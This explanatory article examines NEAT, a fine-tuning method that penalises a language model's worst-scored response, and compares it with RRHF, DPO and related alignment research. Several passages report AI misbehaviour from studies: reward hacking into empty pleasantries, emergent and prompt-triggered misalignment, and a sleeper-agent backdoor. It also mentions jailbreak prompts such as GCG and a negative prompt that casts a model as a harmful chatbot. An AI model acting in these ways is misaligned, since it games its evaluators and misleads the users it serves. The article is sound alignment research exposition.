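# Penalising a language model on its worst-scored response: effects on harmful output, fluency and helpfulness

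## What does it mean to train a model away from a response?

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learnt to predict text from a large general collection. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, mostly by training the model to make good example answers more likely. A smaller group of methods also makes bad answers less likely. *Negative-Prompt-driven Alignment for Generative Language Model* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called NEAT. It collects several responses to each query (the user's input), scores them with a second model, trains the language model towards the best-scored response and subtracts the loss on the worst-scored one. Whether that subtraction makes a model less harmful, and how much fluency and helpfulness the model loses, depend on a few quantities from ordinary language-model training.

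### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the query and the tokens that came before. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this for a response *y* of *T* tokens to a query *x* as

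$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the query is "What colour is the sky?", the response is "It is blue", and each word is one token. The model might give these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| blue | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Whole response | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The last figure is the log-likelihood of the response, the logarithm of its probability. Logarithms are used because they turn the product into a sum, and the product of several hundred probabilities is too small to compute with reliably. The cross-entropy loss is the log-likelihood with its sign changed, here 2.30, so a more likely response has a lower loss.

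Longer responses accumulate more loss because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the average loss per token, which is 0.77 here. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, here 2.15, which means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency, but it measures how predictable a text is, and a false or useless answer can be very predictable.

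### Raising and lowering the loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a query and a response that the developer wants the model to imitate, and lowers the cross-entropy loss on that response. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters θ that would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x, y; \theta)$$

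Here *L* is the cross-entropy loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After some steps, the three probabilities in the example might be 0.6, 0.85 and 0.4. The response would then have a probability of 0.204, a loss of 1.59 and a perplexity of 1.70.

Gradient ascent trains a model away from a response by making the same update with a plus sign in place of the minus, as *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes. From the same starting point, the probabilities might fall to 0.4, 0.75 and 0.1, giving the response a probability of 0.03, a loss of 3.51 and a perplexity of 3.22.

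Much of the research on gradient ascent is about "unlearning", the attempt to make a model forget particular text. *Learn while Unlearn* (2024) follows earlier work by Jang and colleagues in negating the usual loss on the passages that the model should forget. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) argues for using the same step against harmful text, and compares it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates responses and training favours those that score well. On its account, RLHF needs many rounds of good and bad samples before harmful tokens become less likely than helpful ones. A developer who has only bad examples, and only wants the model to stop producing such text, can lower the probability of those tokens directly, using about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that unlearning researchers sometimes regard gradient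 ascent as coarse, but argues that large language models should have enough capacity to tolerate the disruption.

SFT can lower the loss only to zero, which it reaches when the response has a probability of one. Gradient ascent has no such limit because, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, the cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If "blue" fell to one chance in a million while the other two tokens kept their original probabilities, the loss on "It is blue" would be 14.7, and further training could still raise it. The probability that "blue" loses has to go to other tokens, and the loss on this response is the same whether it goes to "grey", to "loud" or to a stray punctuation mark. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that some models produce after gradient ascent to the lack of an upper limit on the loss.

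### Finding a best and a worst response

A training program that moves towards some responses and away from others needs a way to tell them apart. Asking a person about every response would be slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model, which takes a query and a response and returns one number as a stand-in for human judgement. It is often a language model with an extra layer that outputs the score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same query, with a human label for the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss for one pair as

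$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *r* is the score, *y_w* the preferred response, *y_l* the other one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to every response to a query would change nothing, so a negative score does not by itself mark a bad response.

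Qiao and colleagues print an example with two harmless responses to a user who asks for recent vampire films. The first recommends the "Blade" trilogy and several other titles, and it scores −5.09. The second lists a couple of films and vaguely offers to suggest something the user has not heard of, and it scores −6.72. If the scores follow the formula above, there is about an 84% chance that a person would prefer the first response.

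The developer can also compare more than two responses to a query, collecting them from the model in training, other models or people, and scoring them all. The best response is the one with the highest score, and the worst is the one with the lowest. The worst response may still be acceptable, since this ranking is only relative to the others.

The human labels in this line of work come mainly from HH-RLHF, the Helpful and Harmless dataset built by the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected it. Paid workers held written conversations with language models. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. In the helpfulness part, they asked for advice or help with a task and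 chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more* harmful one, so those conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The first round yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, and later rounds added 74,000 and 2,000 respectively.

Researchers generally train on HH-RLHF as a set of conversations that each end in a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. When the aim is harmlessness, the response a worker picked in the red-teaming part therefore has to count as the rejected one. Versions of the dataset differ in size. Rafailov and colleagues describe 170,000 dialogues, while Qiao and colleagues used 112,000 samples for training and 12,500 for testing.

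The labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor. A "rejected" label also means only that the response lost to one particular alternative, so the response may be dangerous or just a slightly less interesting list of films.

### RRHF, the direct ancestor

NEAT builds on RRHF, short for Rank Responses to align Human Feedback, which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. In its standard form the method collects and scores the responses before training begins. For each response *y_i* it then computes the log-likelihood under the model in training and divides by the number of tokens:

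$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log p(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Without dividing by the number of tokens, long responses would nearly always score lower than short ones. The three-token response "It is blue" has a log-likelihood of −2.30, or −0.77 per token. A six-token response with a log-likelihood of −3.00 is less likely as a whole, but its per-token score is higher, at −0.50.

RRHF then compares every pair of responses to the query and adds up a ranking loss, in which *r_i* is the reward model's score for response *y_i*:

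$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

A pair adds to this loss only when the lower-scored response has the higher length-normalised log-likelihood. If the reward model had scored "It is blue" above the six-token response, the pair would add 0.27, and training would make the shorter response more likely and the longer one less likely. A correctly ordered pair adds nothing, however small the gap, whereas some earlier ranking losses required a minimum gap, called a margin. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out because they got good results without it and it would have been another setting to tune.

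The second part of RRHF is an SFT term, the cross-entropy loss on the best-scored response, and the total is the plain sum:

$$L = L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Liu and colleagues print the formula with an adjustable weight on the SFT term. The original gives both terms equal weight, but as written, the SFT term can be much larger than the ranking loss on a long response, because it sums the loss over all the tokens while the ranking loss compares averages per token. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the ranking loss by 10 and by 100, and got worse results in preliminary runs.

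The ranking loss still seems to matter. Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, using four sampled responses and the dataset's own pair for each query. Training with both the ranking loss and the SFT term raised Alpaca's average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, while training with the SFT term alone raised it only to −1.14. The SFT-only gain of 0.04 could be chance, because three runs of a closely similar set-up varied by the same amount, from −1.05 to −1.01. In a separate human comparison, people preferred the RRHF model's response to the dataset's chosen one in 59 cases, preferred the chosen one in 11 and called 30 a tie.

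In another experiment, they sampled new responses from the model as it trained instead of preparing them all in advance. The average reward jumped to 0.34, far above any other result in the paper, but the model was producing friendly, empty pleasantries. Perplexity, measured with a separate model (gpt2-medium), rose to 63.78, compared with about 14 or 15 for Alpaca with responses prepared in advance. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model brought the reward down to −0.86 and the perplexity to 19.76.

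RRHF already trains a model away from some responses, but only until the model ranks the responses in the right order. NEAT keeps both of RRHF's loss terms and also subtracts the loss on the worst-scored response.

The other method that recurs in the evidence is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with which Rafailov and colleagues train a model on chosen and rejected pairs without a separate reward model, by lowering

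$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where *p_ref* comes from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training, and τ sets how closely training holds the new model to it. Each update pushes the chosen response *y_w* up and the rejected response *y_l* down, with a weight that shrinks as the model comes to order the pair correctly.

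Plain gradient ascent has neither RRHF's cut-off nor DPO's shrinking weight.

### What testers ask the model

Readers can learn little from a finding that a method reduces harmful output unless they know which prompts the study used. Studies in this literature use three kinds of prompts, and a good result on one kind does not carry over to the others.

*Plain harmful requests* ask openly for something harmful. Bai and colleagues mention a user who wants help planning a bank robbery. The model passes if it declines the request or steers the user elsewhere.

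*Instructions to act harmfully* tell the model to behave badly and then add a question, which may be innocent. Qiao and colleagues used a negative prompt of this kind to obtain bad responses during training. It tells the model to act as "a helpless and harmful chatbot" and give misleading answers, and the user's question follows. If the question is how to use a screwdriver, all the danger comes from the instruction, so a model that ignores the instruction and explains how to use a screwdriver has responded well.

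In safety testing, *adversarial prompts* are inputs that a person or a search program has reworked to get past a model's safety training. They may ask for the same forbidden content as a plain request, but the attacker looks for wording that the model will answer instead of refusing. A model can decline every plain request in a test set and still fail badly on adversarial ones.

The red-teaming conversations in HH-RLHF can contain both open requests and handwritten attempts at deception, because Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be free to trick and exploit the models over several turns. A good score on them is some evidence about how a model handles hostile users, but it does not measure resistance to prompts that an attacker has optimised against that model.

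## How does the worst-response penalty work, and why add it?

NEAT adds the penalty term to RRHF and also samples new responses from the model during training, some of them after instructing it to behave badly.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a query from HH-RLHF and its two responses from the dataset. The training program then samples more responses to the same query from the current model, one with a positive prompt, which requests the kind of answer people prefer, and one with a negative prompt, which casts the model as a harmful chatbot. Qiao and colleagues sample at temperature 1, so the program picks each token with the probability that the model gives it. They include both prompts when they describe the sampling, but in their results they list the version with positive prompts separately, as NEAT-PP. Plain NEAT may therefore have used only the negative prompt.

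An earlier method, *RLCD* (2023), also used pairs of prompts to produce better and worse responses. It recommends that the positive prompt be more likely to bring out the desired quality, and that the two prompts otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, differing for instance only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". Similar wording keeps unrelated differences out of the responses. This matters particularly for NEAT because its penalty acts on every token of the worst response. If the negative prompt also makes the model curt, training will discourage curtness along with harm.

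The reward model scores all the responses, old and new, and the program updates the language model to lower

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha L_{\text{rank}} - \beta L_{\text{pen}}$$

The ranking loss is unchanged from RRHF, and so is the SFT term on the best-scored response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t})$$

The penalty term has the same form as the SFT term but uses the worst-scored response:

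$$L_{\text{pen}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_{\text{worst},t} \mid x, y_{\text{worst},<t})$$

The weights α and β set how much the ranking loss and the penalty count.

Suppose the query is "How do I learn to use a screwdriver?" and the pool holds four responses. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Where it came from | Reward score | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
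| Explains how to match the tool to the screw and turn it | Positive prompt | −2.5 | 40 | −40 | −1.0 |
| Asks what job the user has in mind | Dataset, chosen | −4.5 | 20 | −18 | −0.9 |
| Remarks that a screwdriver is a tool | Dataset, rejected | −5.0 | 10 | −12 | −1.2 |
| Tells the user to grip it by the metal tip | Negative prompt | −9.0 | 20 | −50 | −2.5 |

The first response gives an SFT term of 40. Only one pair is in the wrong order. The clarifying question has a lower reward than the explanation but a higher log-likelihood per token, so the ranking loss is 0.1. The last response gives a penalty term of 50. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the total is 40 + 0.1 − 5, or 35.1.

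If an update lowers the log-likelihood of the dangerous advice from −50 to −60 and changes nothing else, the penalty term rises to 60 and the total falls to 34.1. Training minimises the total, and the penalty term is subtracted from it, so training pushes the loss on the worst response up. Each update combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best response with gradient ascent, scaled by β, on the loss for the worst one.

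The new samples can also change which response the model imitates. In the example, the SFT term would have trained the model to answer with a clarifying question if there had been no positive prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that RRHF brings a model roughly to the level of the best responses it trains on. Their best Alpaca model reached an average reward of −0.96, compared with −0.97 for the best of four responses sampled from the original Alpaca. Giving the model a better response to imitate could therefore raise NEAT's reward scores even without the penalty.

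### The case for the penalty

RRHF's ranking loss can fall to zero while a bad response is still likely. Suppose a good and a bad response have ten tokens each, with log-likelihoods per token of −0.50 and −0.51. The good response already ranks higher, so this pair adds nothing to the loss. But the whole responses have probabilities of 0.67% and 0.61%, so the model would produce the bad one about nine times for every ten times it produced the good one. The penalty term would still be 5.1 and would still push the bad response's probability down.

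Differences in length can make the problem worse, because the ranking loss compares average log-probabilities per token. A good response of 40 tokens at −0.5 per token ranks above a bad response of five tokens at −0.6, but the model would give that exact bad response about 5% of the time and that exact good response about twice in a billion. The comparison overstates the danger, because many other long answers may be just as good. Still, giving a short bad answer one time in twenty is a real fault, and the ranking loss would not correct it.

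*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) treats RRHF's cut-off, which stops the loss once a pair is in the right order, as a useful constraint. It criticises RRHF for pushing the bad response down with full weight until then, however small the error. The paper links the poor results that Yuan and colleagues got from larger ranking weights to this needless lowering of bad responses. NEAT's penalty removes the cut-off for the worst response. A margin in the ranking loss would be a more cautious remedy for near-ties, since the push would still stop once the margin was reached.

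Qiao and colleagues' second reason for a penalty is that the SFT term uses only the best response. Training on that response lowers the probability of other tokens at each of its positions. But once a bad response diverges from the best one, its later tokens follow different text, and the SFT term doesn't directly lower their probability.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and tracked the log-likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones. The researchers attribute this to the model learning the general style of dialogue, which chosen and rejected responses share. The rise might be smaller in a model that can already hold a conversation, because it has less of that style to learn.

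Hong and colleagues responded by adding a penalty to the SFT term, with a weight of 0.1 to 0.25 in their larger models. It compares the odds of the chosen response with those of the rejected one, and weakens as the chosen response becomes relatively more likely. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred Phi-2's answers 48.4% of the time after SFT alone, 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO, and 71.8% with their method, ORPO. Although this tests instruction following rather than harmlessness, the result supports giving the model some signal about rejected responses during fine-tuning, but doesn't particularly support a penalty that never weakens.

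The remaining argument is that most pairs in the data are close calls. Qiao and colleagues scored the HH-RLHF pairs with a reward model and found that only about 25% differed by more than 1.0, and fewer than 0.5% by more than 5.0, which in a set of 112,000 pairs is fewer than 560. If the reward model follows the usual formula, a gap of 1.0 means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scored response, and a gap of 5.0 means over 99%.

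Yuan and colleagues found a similarly small difference with another reward model. The dataset's good responses averaged −1.24 and its bad ones −1.48, and a gap of 0.24 corresponds to preferring the good response about 56% of the time. Scores from different reward models do not share a scale, but in both cases the typical "bad" response is only slightly worse than the good one it is paired with, so penalising it would teach the model little about serious harm.

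Negative prompts elicit clearly bad responses, which a well-behaved model seldom gives to ordinary questions. This is a good reason to collect such responses, but it doesn't show how to use them. A developer could add them to the ranking loss, or use them as rejected responses in DPO, without subtracting any loss.

### Are good examples enough?

Qiao and colleagues argue that earlier alignment methods concentrated on positive examples and neglected negative ones. If good examples can correct a model by themselves, a penalty adds risk for little gain. Recent experiments conflict on whether they can. Many of these experiments come from work on "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other areas. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may recommend crimes to a user who asks how to make money.

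The most direct support for negative examples comes from *Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026). Kolář fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a code-hacking task known to cause emergent misalignment, and had a frozen copy of the model judge whether each answer complied with Asimov's laws of robotics. When an answer failed, the method generated an ethical alternative, then used the failed answer as the rejected response and the alternative as the chosen response for DPO. The training loss was the SFT loss on the hacking task plus 0.1 times the DPO loss.

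A larger model then scored answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. Over five runs, the average score was 91 with the DPO term and 85 without any correction. Kolář reports that he could not steer the model with SFT alone, which uses no negative examples, and he calls the negative examples critical. He gives no figures for those attempts, so it is unclear whether SFT failed completely or just did worse. His single-author preprint also tests DPO, which has a reference model and a shrinking weight, so its success may not carry over to NEAT's subtraction.

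Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that good examples alone could be enough to realign a model. They first made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned it on secure code, and after about 120 samples the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code, brought the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

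The timing of the bad training may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues finished teaching the bad behaviour before they began correcting it, whereas Kolář's main experiment corrected the model while the hacking task was still reinforcing the bad behaviour. Good examples might repair finished damage but fail to overcome bad training that is still going on. The models also differ greatly in size. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this kind of misalignment, and some of the other bad behaviours they measured had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

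For DPO, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the chosen responses matter much more than the rejected ones. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance changed little. When they kept the rejected responses fixed and improved the chosen ones, performance rose consistently. Their analysis gives the model that minimises the DPO loss as

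$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\tau} p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where *p_chosen* and *p_rejected* describe how often each response appears in the data as chosen or rejected. A response that almost never appears as chosen gets a probability near zero under many different sets of rejected responses, so their exact quality often makes little difference. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and τ is 1, *p_rejected* and *p_ref* cancel. The ideal model then simply reproduces the chosen responses, which is also the aim of SFT.

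Pan and colleagues also examined a simplified version in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model generates the rejected ones as it trains. They found that this is effectively SFT on the chosen responses. NEAT seems similar, but its bad responses come from a model given a negative prompt, so they don't represent what the model would normally write. The result therefore weakens the general case for negative examples but doesn't rule out a benefit from NEAT's unusually bad ones.

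Negative examples play a stronger role in reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) removed either the good or the bad samples from each batch before the update. Training on one kind often worked about as well as training on both, although a 7-billion-parameter model got worse when trained only on good samples. Models trained only on bad samples generalised best to other problems, while good samples were important for fitting the training data. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) also finds that negative and positive examples differ in both the kind and the size of their effect on training. These findings are weaker evidence about HH-RLHF, because a wrong solution to a mathematics problem is a much clearer negative example than a slightly less popular chatbot reply.

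A model can also become more resistant to harmful requests without seeing any harmful examples. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to agree with 45 statements of desirable personality traits, such as "I choose words with care", and disagree with 21 statements of undesirable ones, such as malice. The method searches for changes to the model's internal activations that would make it answer wrongly, then trains it to answer correctly despite them. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the success rate of openly harmful requests fell from 17% to 5%. For GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text to add to a request, it fell from 27% to zero.

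The same method helped Llama 2 much less, lowering GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%. The Llama 3 model trained this way also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, so some of the improvement may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious. Because the training deliberately disturbs the model's activations, the experiment also provides little evidence about plain SFT. It does rule out the strong claim that a model must be trained on harmful responses to resist harmful requests.

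### Which prompt does the penalty act on?

Good examples may repair a model on only some prompts, even when the repair appears complete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the sequence of insecure code followed by good examples, this time with 10,000 helpful and harmless chat responses. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of ordinary questions. The rate was 0.41% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code training. That is still low, but GPT-4o without this fine-tuning scored zero.

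The difference was far larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 25% of the time with the coding prompt. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was still 22.3%.

NEAT faces a similar problem because it collects bad responses in one setting and seems to penalise them in another. Qiao and colleagues write that the penalty deters bad content "even given negative prompts". Yet their algorithm stores each sampled response with the plain query, and their equation for the penalty conditions on that query alone. If *n* stands for the negative prompt, the response came from the model under *n* and *x* together, while the penalty lowers

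$$\log p(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x) \quad\text{and not}\quad \log p(y_{\text{worst}} \mid n, x)$$

In the screwdriver example, the advice to grip the metal tip had a log-likelihood of −50 under the plain query. After an instruction to give misleading answers, it might be −15. Lowering the −50 to −60 makes an already improbable response even rarer for ordinary users, but the equation does not directly lower the −15.

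The equations may not match the program exactly. They also omit the negative prompt from the sampling step, although Qiao and colleagues say in the text that they used it there. Perhaps they dropped the prompt from all the equations to simplify the notation, while the program kept it in the model's input when computing the penalty. Only the training code could settle this. If the program did keep it, the penalty would directly train the model not to obey the negative prompt, but protection for a user who simply asks the question would depend on that effect carrying over to inputs without the prompt.

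For the method as described, the claim about negative prompts holds only if the penalty's effect generalises in several ways. Lowering the probability of a response after the plain query must also lower it after the negative prompt. The effect must then extend to the many other bad answers the model could give under the same prompt, since blocking one sentence is of little use if the model gives a paraphrase instead. To protect against real attackers, it must also extend to instructions that never appeared in training.

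Some spread is likely, because the model uses the same parameters with and without the negative prompt. But the model can also reduce the loss by learning to detect the negative prompt, which is easy to identify at the start of the input. A model that gives misleading answers only when the prompt is present would do well on every term of the loss as written.

Dubiński and colleagues found behaviour tied to a prompt in this way even when the training responses came from the model itself. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction in the prompt. Without the instruction, the model seemed unaffected on broader questions about its values and aims. With the exact instruction, about 12% of its answers to those questions were misaligned. Because NEAT trains a model away from bad responses rather than towards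 them, this experiment shows only that such a separation between behaviour with and without the prompt is possible. Kolář's method had a related difficulty with a "sleeper agent", a model whose bad behaviour appears only after a trigger. His check found nothing to correct while the behaviour was dormant, but it worked once the trigger had brought it out.

The mismatch also weakens the argument from RRHF's cut-off, which concerns bad responses that the model is still likely to give. A response that needed a negative prompt to appear is probably already unlikely under the plain query. Much of the penalty would then apply to responses that ordinary users would hardly ever see, unless its effect spreads to more likely ones.

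Researchers could check for that spread during training, because NEAT keeps sampling from the current model under the negative prompt. If the penalty also affects responses to that prompt, their reward scores should rise over time, and the prompt should gradually stop producing bad responses. Researchers would need to repeat the run with β set to zero to separate the penalty's effect from that of the other two terms.

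## How does the penalty interact with the SFT term?

The SFT term and the penalty term act on the same parameters. At the start of a response they may also act on the same predictions, because the best and worst responses to a query can share their first few words. Depending on how far the responses have diverged, the two terms can reinforce each other, cancel or act separately. The derivation below leaves out the ranking loss, which adds nothing for pairs already in the right order.

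### The gradient at one position

At each position, a language model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and all the others less likely. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

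Suppose the best response has token *b* at some position. The SFT term there is −log *p_b*, and its derivative with respect to the logit of any token *k* is

$$p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = b]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the same expression, which is the gap between the model's current prediction and its target. Training steps against the gradient, so the logit of *b* rises and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's probability.

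If the worst response has token *w* at its own position, the subtracted penalty contributes β log *p_w* to the total loss. Its derivative is

$$\beta\,(\mathbf{1}[k = w] - p_k)$$

The two responses share a context when the query and all the preceding tokens are the same. Both derivatives then apply to the same logits and add up to

$$g_k = (1-\beta)\,p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = b] + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[k = w]$$

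A good and a bad answer to the screwdriver question might both begin with "Hold the screwdriver". Over those words *b* and *w* are the same token, and the gradient becomes

$$g_k = (1-\beta)\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = b])$$

When the best and worst responses share an opening, the gradient on those words is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by 1 − β. With β at 0.1, the model learns the opening at 90% of the usual strength. With β at 1, it learns nothing from those words, and with β above 1, training makes it less likely to produce the opening of its own best response.

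The SFT term and the penalty work together at the first word where the answers differ. For example, if the SFT answer has "handle" there and the penalised answer has "tip", the SFT term raises the logit of "handle" and the penalty lowers the logit of "tip".

From the next word onwards the contexts differ. The model predicts the rest of the bad answer from a context that includes "Hold the screwdriver by the tip", which never occurs in the good answer, so only the penalty acts on those predictions. With a learning rate of η, one step lowers the logit of *w* by ηβ(1 − *p_w*) and raises the logit of every other token *k* by ηβ*p_k*. The loss specifies no replacement for *w*, so the biggest increases go to the other tokens that are already most likely. Halfway through a harmful answer, those may well be other ways to continue the harmful answer.

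### A worked example

Suppose the model can choose among four tokens at one position. The first continues the worst response, the second begins a refusal (the best response here), the third begins a paraphrase of the worst response, and the fourth leads to something unrelated. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that we take one step of size 1 directly on the logits.

With both terms active, the logits change by −0.75 for the worst token, +0.9 for the best, −0.1 for the paraphrase and −0.05 for the other token. The table gives the resulting probabilities and those for each term alone.

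| Token | Before | SFT term alone | Both terms | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.235 | 0.416 |
| Best (refusal) | 0.2 | 0.444 | 0.490 | 0.236 |
| Paraphrase of the worst | 0.2 | 0.163 | 0.180 | 0.236 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.112 |

In a shared context, the penalty is useful because it makes the refusal more likely and the worst token less likely than the SFT term alone does. It also restores some of the probability that the paraphrase lost to the SFT term, but the combined probability of the two harmful tokens still falls from 0.465 to 0.415.

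The last column is for a context that belongs only to the worst response. In that context, the paraphrase gains as much as the refusal because the two started out equally likely. The penalised token loses 0.084, and about 43% of that goes to the paraphrase. If the paraphrase had started out more likely than the refusal, it would have gained more.

### The squeezing effect

In the example every other token gained from the penalty, but only because the worst token was likely to begin with. For a small step, the log-probability of any other token *k* changes by approximately

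$$\Delta \log p_k \approx \eta\beta\Big(p_k + p_w - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

A token therefore gains only if its probability is above the sum of the squared probabilities minus *p_w*. In the example, this threshold was 0.34 − 0.5 = −0.16, so every token was above it.

Now suppose the penalised token has a probability of only 0.01 and the other three have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.09. The threshold is 0.53, which only the most likely token exceeds. One step of the same size, with β still at 0.5, raises that token from 0.70 to 0.756. The next two fall from 0.20 to 0.168 and from 0.09 to 0.072. The penalised token loses only about 0.005, so nearly all of the most likely token's gain comes from the two tokens that were not penalised.

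Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They show that gradient ascent on an output's loss always lowers that output's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely alternative. The probabilities of the other outputs tend to fall, and they fall further when the model's predictions are concentrated on a few outputs or when the penalised output was already improbable.

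They use the effect to explain why DPO often works better when the responses come from the model being trained. A model's own samples tend to be likely under that model, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. NEAT also samples from the current model, but it uses a negative prompt to do so. If the penalty conditions on the plain query alone, the resulting response may be as improbable as one written by someone else. The squeezing would probably be strongest in the first few tokens of such a response. Once a harmful opening is in the context, the rest of the answer may no longer be improbable, which is closer to the case in the last column of the table.

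Ren and Sutherland tested whether the effect occurs in language models by running SFT and then DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 training examples from HH-RLHF or from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. For 500 of the queries, they tracked the log-likelihood of many kinds of response, including rewordings by ChatGPT and random sentences.

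During DPO nearly all of these responses became less likely, including the chosen ones. To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers added up the log-likelihoods of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), whereas SFT had raised the log-likelihood of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90. Probability was concentrating on the tokens that were already most likely, which the researchers suggest could explain why some models start repeating phrases after this kind of training.

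Rewordings of the rejected response also became less likely, which is more encouraging than the worked example would suggest. Their probability fell more slowly than that of the rejected response itself, but faster than that of rewordings of the chosen one. The logit calculation treats each context separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so lowering the probability of one sentence also tends to lower that of similar sentences. These results come from DPO on fairly small models, but they are some evidence that a penalty can affect more than the exact words it is applied to.

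Ren and Sutherland also tried a counterintuitive remedy, running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat those of the usual pipeline in 47% of comparisons before DPO, 65% after two epochs of DPO, 69% after four and 67% after six. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figures were 47%, 52%, 60% and 54%.

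NEAT has no such preparatory stage because it runs SFT and the penalty together from the start. The remedy would also be harder to justify for NEAT, since a developer would first have to teach the model to give the harmful advice requested in the negative prompt.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but the paper argues that the reduction is often too small, so the rejected response still contributes too large a gradient. Negative prompts probably produce many easy negatives, and NEAT's penalty doesn't reduce their weight at all.

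### The balance shifts during training

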